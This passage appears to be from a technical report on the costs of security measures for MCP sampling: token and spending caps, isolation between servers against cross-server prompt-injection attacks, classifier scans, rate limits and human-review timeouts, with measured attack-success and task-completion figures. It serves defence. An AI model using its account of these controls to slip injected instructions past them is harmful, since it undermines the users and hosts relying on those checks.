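A low token limit would make Secret MCP useless. The server requests at least 131,072 output tokens for each document and treats a reply that reaches the limit as a failure. Three sample documents published with the software average about 16,000 words, so a limit of 1,000 tokens would cut them off near the start.

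Even a spending limit can block Secret MCP unnecessarily. A host that reserves the maximum cost before each run would have to set aside about $1.97 per document, at the price of $15 per million output tokens assumed earlier. A budget of $0.50 a day would block the first request, although the document would probably use only a fraction of the reserved tokens. The user needs a way to raise the limit for a server whose legitimate tasks require long outputs.

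Content filters could interfere with discord-mcp because its abuse detector deliberately sends the model the kind of messages that a filter is likely to flag. The server also adds a warning not to follow instructions in the messages, and a crude pattern scan might wrongly flag the warning itself as an attack.

### How many clients and servers use sampling

Apify's *MCP Client Capabilities* (2025), a public list of clients and their features, shows 7 of 39 clients supporting sampling in its February 2026 edition. The seven include VS Code, Mistral's Le Chat and two JetBrains assistants. ChatGPT is among the clients without it.

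The true share could be higher, because a cross in the table may mean only that nobody has recorded the feature. The list shows no support for tools in 11 of the 39 clients, including Le Chat, although tools are the main reason to have an MCP client. It also shows no sampling in goose, contrary to other documentation.

There seems to be no published count of servers that use sampling, though Van Gent acknowledges that some people still use it. The Model Context Protocol proposal for multi round-trip requests attributes the low uptake among remote servers to the difficulty of running the older method.

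Refusing sampling probably makes no difference to most users today, because their client never offered it. It does affect the smaller group whose tools depend on sampling.

### What isolation costs in completed tasks

Isolation between servers affects many more people, because it can block ordinary tool use. Maloyan and Namiot give the example of a user who wants to read a configuration file with one server and then query a database with another. Strict isolation would stop the second server from receiving anything the first one returned.

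They measured attack success and task completion at three levels of isolation:

| Isolation between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user approves each flow of data | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Strict | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user seems a good tradeoff, since it lowers attack success by 29.6 percentage points and task completion by 6.8. Switching from this to strict isolation lowers attack success by another 23.0 points, but it also lowers task completion by another 25.6.

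About a third of the tasks that succeed without isolation fail under strict isolation, presumably because they need to move data between servers. Someone who uses one server at a time would see few of these failures. A host can also isolate only its sampling runs and let servers work together in the main conversation, which would avoid most of the failures but leave the main conversation open to attacks between servers.

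The table is inconsistent with the results for AttestMCP, the extension that tags each request with its origin, and the discrepancy is unexplained. According to Maloyan and Namiot, AttestMCP asks the user by default, so its attack success rate should be about 31.7%. They instead report 8.7% for attacks between servers, the same as for strict isolation.

AttestMCP's certificates and signatures might explain some of the difference, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if they lowered the rate to the same decimal. The researchers may instead have tested AttestMCP with strict isolation, or assumed that users refuse every malicious flow. They do state that their attack figures assume users review these prompts carefully, which many people don't.

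The AttestMCP evaluation doesn't report how many tasks agents completed with AttestMCP switched on. Until someone measures both figures in the same test, it isn't safe to expect 8.7% attack success together with 87.4% task completion. A developer who wants the lower attack rate should plan for the completion rate of strict isolation.

Maloyan and Namiot also tested a simpler measure, which was less effective. When they added an instruction to the system prompt not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, attack success fell from 61.3% to 47.2%. They give no completion rate for that test either. All these results come from 2024 models, so the trade-off may have changed.

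### Where the delay comes from

Most of the automatic delay in a sampling request comes from the model. Maloyan and Namiot estimate that a typical model call takes 0.5 to 2 seconds, though a long answer takes much longer. They measured a median network delay of 12.4 milliseconds for a local server and 23.7 for one reached over HTTP.

AttestMCP's signature checks add a median of 8.3 ms to the first message and 2.4 ms to later ones, once the client has stored the server's certificate. The listed operations add up to only 4.6 ms and 0.7 ms, so more than half of the 2.4 ms has no stated cause. Medians don't have to add up exactly, but this gap is large. The delay hardly matters to the user, because it is at most about 22 ms for 99% of first messages, a small fraction of a typical model call.

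A classifier's delay depends on its size, the length of the text and the hardware. The example below assumes 0.1 seconds per scan, which is a guess for a small classifier.

Suppose a tool needs three rounds of sampling, with one request in each. The host scans every request and every reply, and a person may spend five seconds reviewing each of them:

| Part | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
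| Model call | 1.5 s | 4.5 s |
| Two scans | 0.2 s | 0.6 s |
| Network | 0.024 s | 0.07 s |
| **Total without a person** | **1.72 s** | **5.2 s** |
| Two reviews by a person | 10 s | 30 s |
| **Total with a person** | **11.72 s** | **35.2 s** |

The scans add about 13% to the automatic time, and waiting for the person makes the whole process almost seven times as long. AttestMCP would add about 25 ms over the eight messages. The table excludes the two model runs in the main conversation, which pick the tool and write the final answer, because they happen with or without sampling.

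Different assumptions can change the result considerably. If the host uses a large general model as its classifier and each scan takes one second, the six scans take 6 seconds and the automatic total rises to about 10.6 seconds. The assumed five seconds for review is too short for anyone to check a long reply. At 240 words a minute, reading one of Secret MCP's 16,000-word documents would take more than an hour.

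Rate limits can add more delay than scans do. Suppose a translator sends ten short requests one after another, each taking 1.72 seconds. Without a limit, the job takes about 17 seconds. Under the token bucket described earlier, which holds four credits and gains one every 15 seconds, the tenth request can't start until 90 seconds have passed. If the host refuses requests instead of queuing them, the fifth one fails. Queuing is better for honest servers, provided that the host also limits the length of the queue.

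Servers can save time by putting independent requests in the same round, which the 2026-07-28 revision allows. If the host runs three such requests in parallel, the automatic part of the example falls from 5.2 seconds to about 1.7, and the user can review all three together. This doesn't work for an agent loop, where each prompt depends on the last reply. A cap on requests per round should allow small batches, or honest servers will have to go back to sending one request per round.

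Scanning replies adds less delay in sampling than in an ordinary chat. A chat program usually shows the answer as the model writes it, so a filter that has to read the whole answer first makes the user wait. As AI SDK explains, a server that uses sampling can't receive a reply piece by piece. It already has to wait for the complete text, so the filter adds only the time the scan takes.

### When a call waits for a person

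Human review can make a call fail as well as delay it. Up to the 2025-11-25 revision, a server sends its sampling request while the client's original call is still open. According to Model Context Protocol, the call then stays open at least until the user responds, and there is no limit on how long that can take.

In the worked example, the call would stay open for about 35 seconds. A load balancer that closes connections after 30 seconds without traffic could end the call during a single long review, even though the server, the client and the user had all acted correctly. A stricter limit of 30 seconds on the whole call would end the example call during the third round, after the user had read several prompts and paid for at least two replies without getting a result.

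Under the project's rules for older connections, developers should set timeouts long enough for human delays. They should also use keepalives, small signals that stop the network from treating a quiet connection as dead. Keepalives don't help if the client itself times out after a fixed period.

A slow model can cause the same problem without any human review. If each of Secret MCP's documents takes 25,000 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second, ten documents take more than 40 minutes. On an older connection, a single tool call has to stay open for that whole time.

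The multi round-trip pattern in the 2026-07-28 revision avoids this because no call stays open while the model runs or the user decides. The worked example becomes four short calls. The client can also save the server's state string so that another process can continue later, according to Model Context Protocol's guide to the Python kit.

The user still has limited time to respond, because the state string normally expires. In the Python kit, the default is 600 seconds for each round. A user who approves a request after eleven minutes gets an error, and the client has to restart the whole call. Completions from earlier rounds are then lost, and the user may have to pay for them again.

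Restarting the server has the same effect by default, because the key that protects the string exists only in the running process. The developer can avoid this with a permanent key, and can also allow more time per round. The optional tasks extension works better for jobs that may wait for days, because the server stores the job's progress and the client checks back later.

Many users may not benefit from the new pattern yet. Zuplo's *MCP compatibility matrix* (2026) found support for the 2026-07-28 revision in only 2 of 22 clients and development kits. Another 8 documented an older revision, and the other 12 didn't document any. Some of these checks date from 31 July, three days after the revision came out, so support has probably grown.

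Updating the software may not be enough either. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a client built with version 2 of the TypeScript kit still uses the older protocol unless its developer turns on the new one. For these clients, the kit can translate a server's new-style request into an old-style one, but the original call then stays open as before.

### An interactive coding tool and an unattended agent

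How much a restriction disrupts work depends on the setting. A developer using an interactive coding tool is there to answer questions and knows why the tool is running, but waiting 35 seconds instead of 5 is annoying when it happens many times a day. The host should therefore use a fast classifier and ask only about unusual requests. It can also set fairly low caps, because the developer can raise one when a legitimate task reaches it.

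Delay matters less for an agent that works overnight. Nobody will notice if a slower, more accurate classifier adds a few seconds to each call, and the host can make requests wait for the rate limit instead of refusing them. Human approval is a bigger problem, because the first request that needs it may hold up the work until morning. With the Python kit's default expiry, an approval given then would come too late.

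*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. Only 37.2% could hold a tool call until the user approved it. More of them (77.2%) let the user choose in advance which servers or tools to enable, and one in five had neither control.

These figures are for tool calls, not sampling, but they show what switching to mandatory approval would involve. Before each tool call, ChatMCP, one of the applications in the study, opens a dialog box that the user can't dismiss without answering. This suits a chat program, but an unattended agent with the same dialog would stop at its first tool call.

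For unattended work, the host can decide beforehand which servers may use sampling, apply fixed rules and caps to their requests, and refuse anything that would need a person. Even a good filter is likely to block a harmless request at some point in a long job, so an agent that abandons the job after any refusal would often fail unnecessarily. *Secret MCP* sensibly marks the affected document as failed and moves on to the next, so the user can retry the failed one in the morning.
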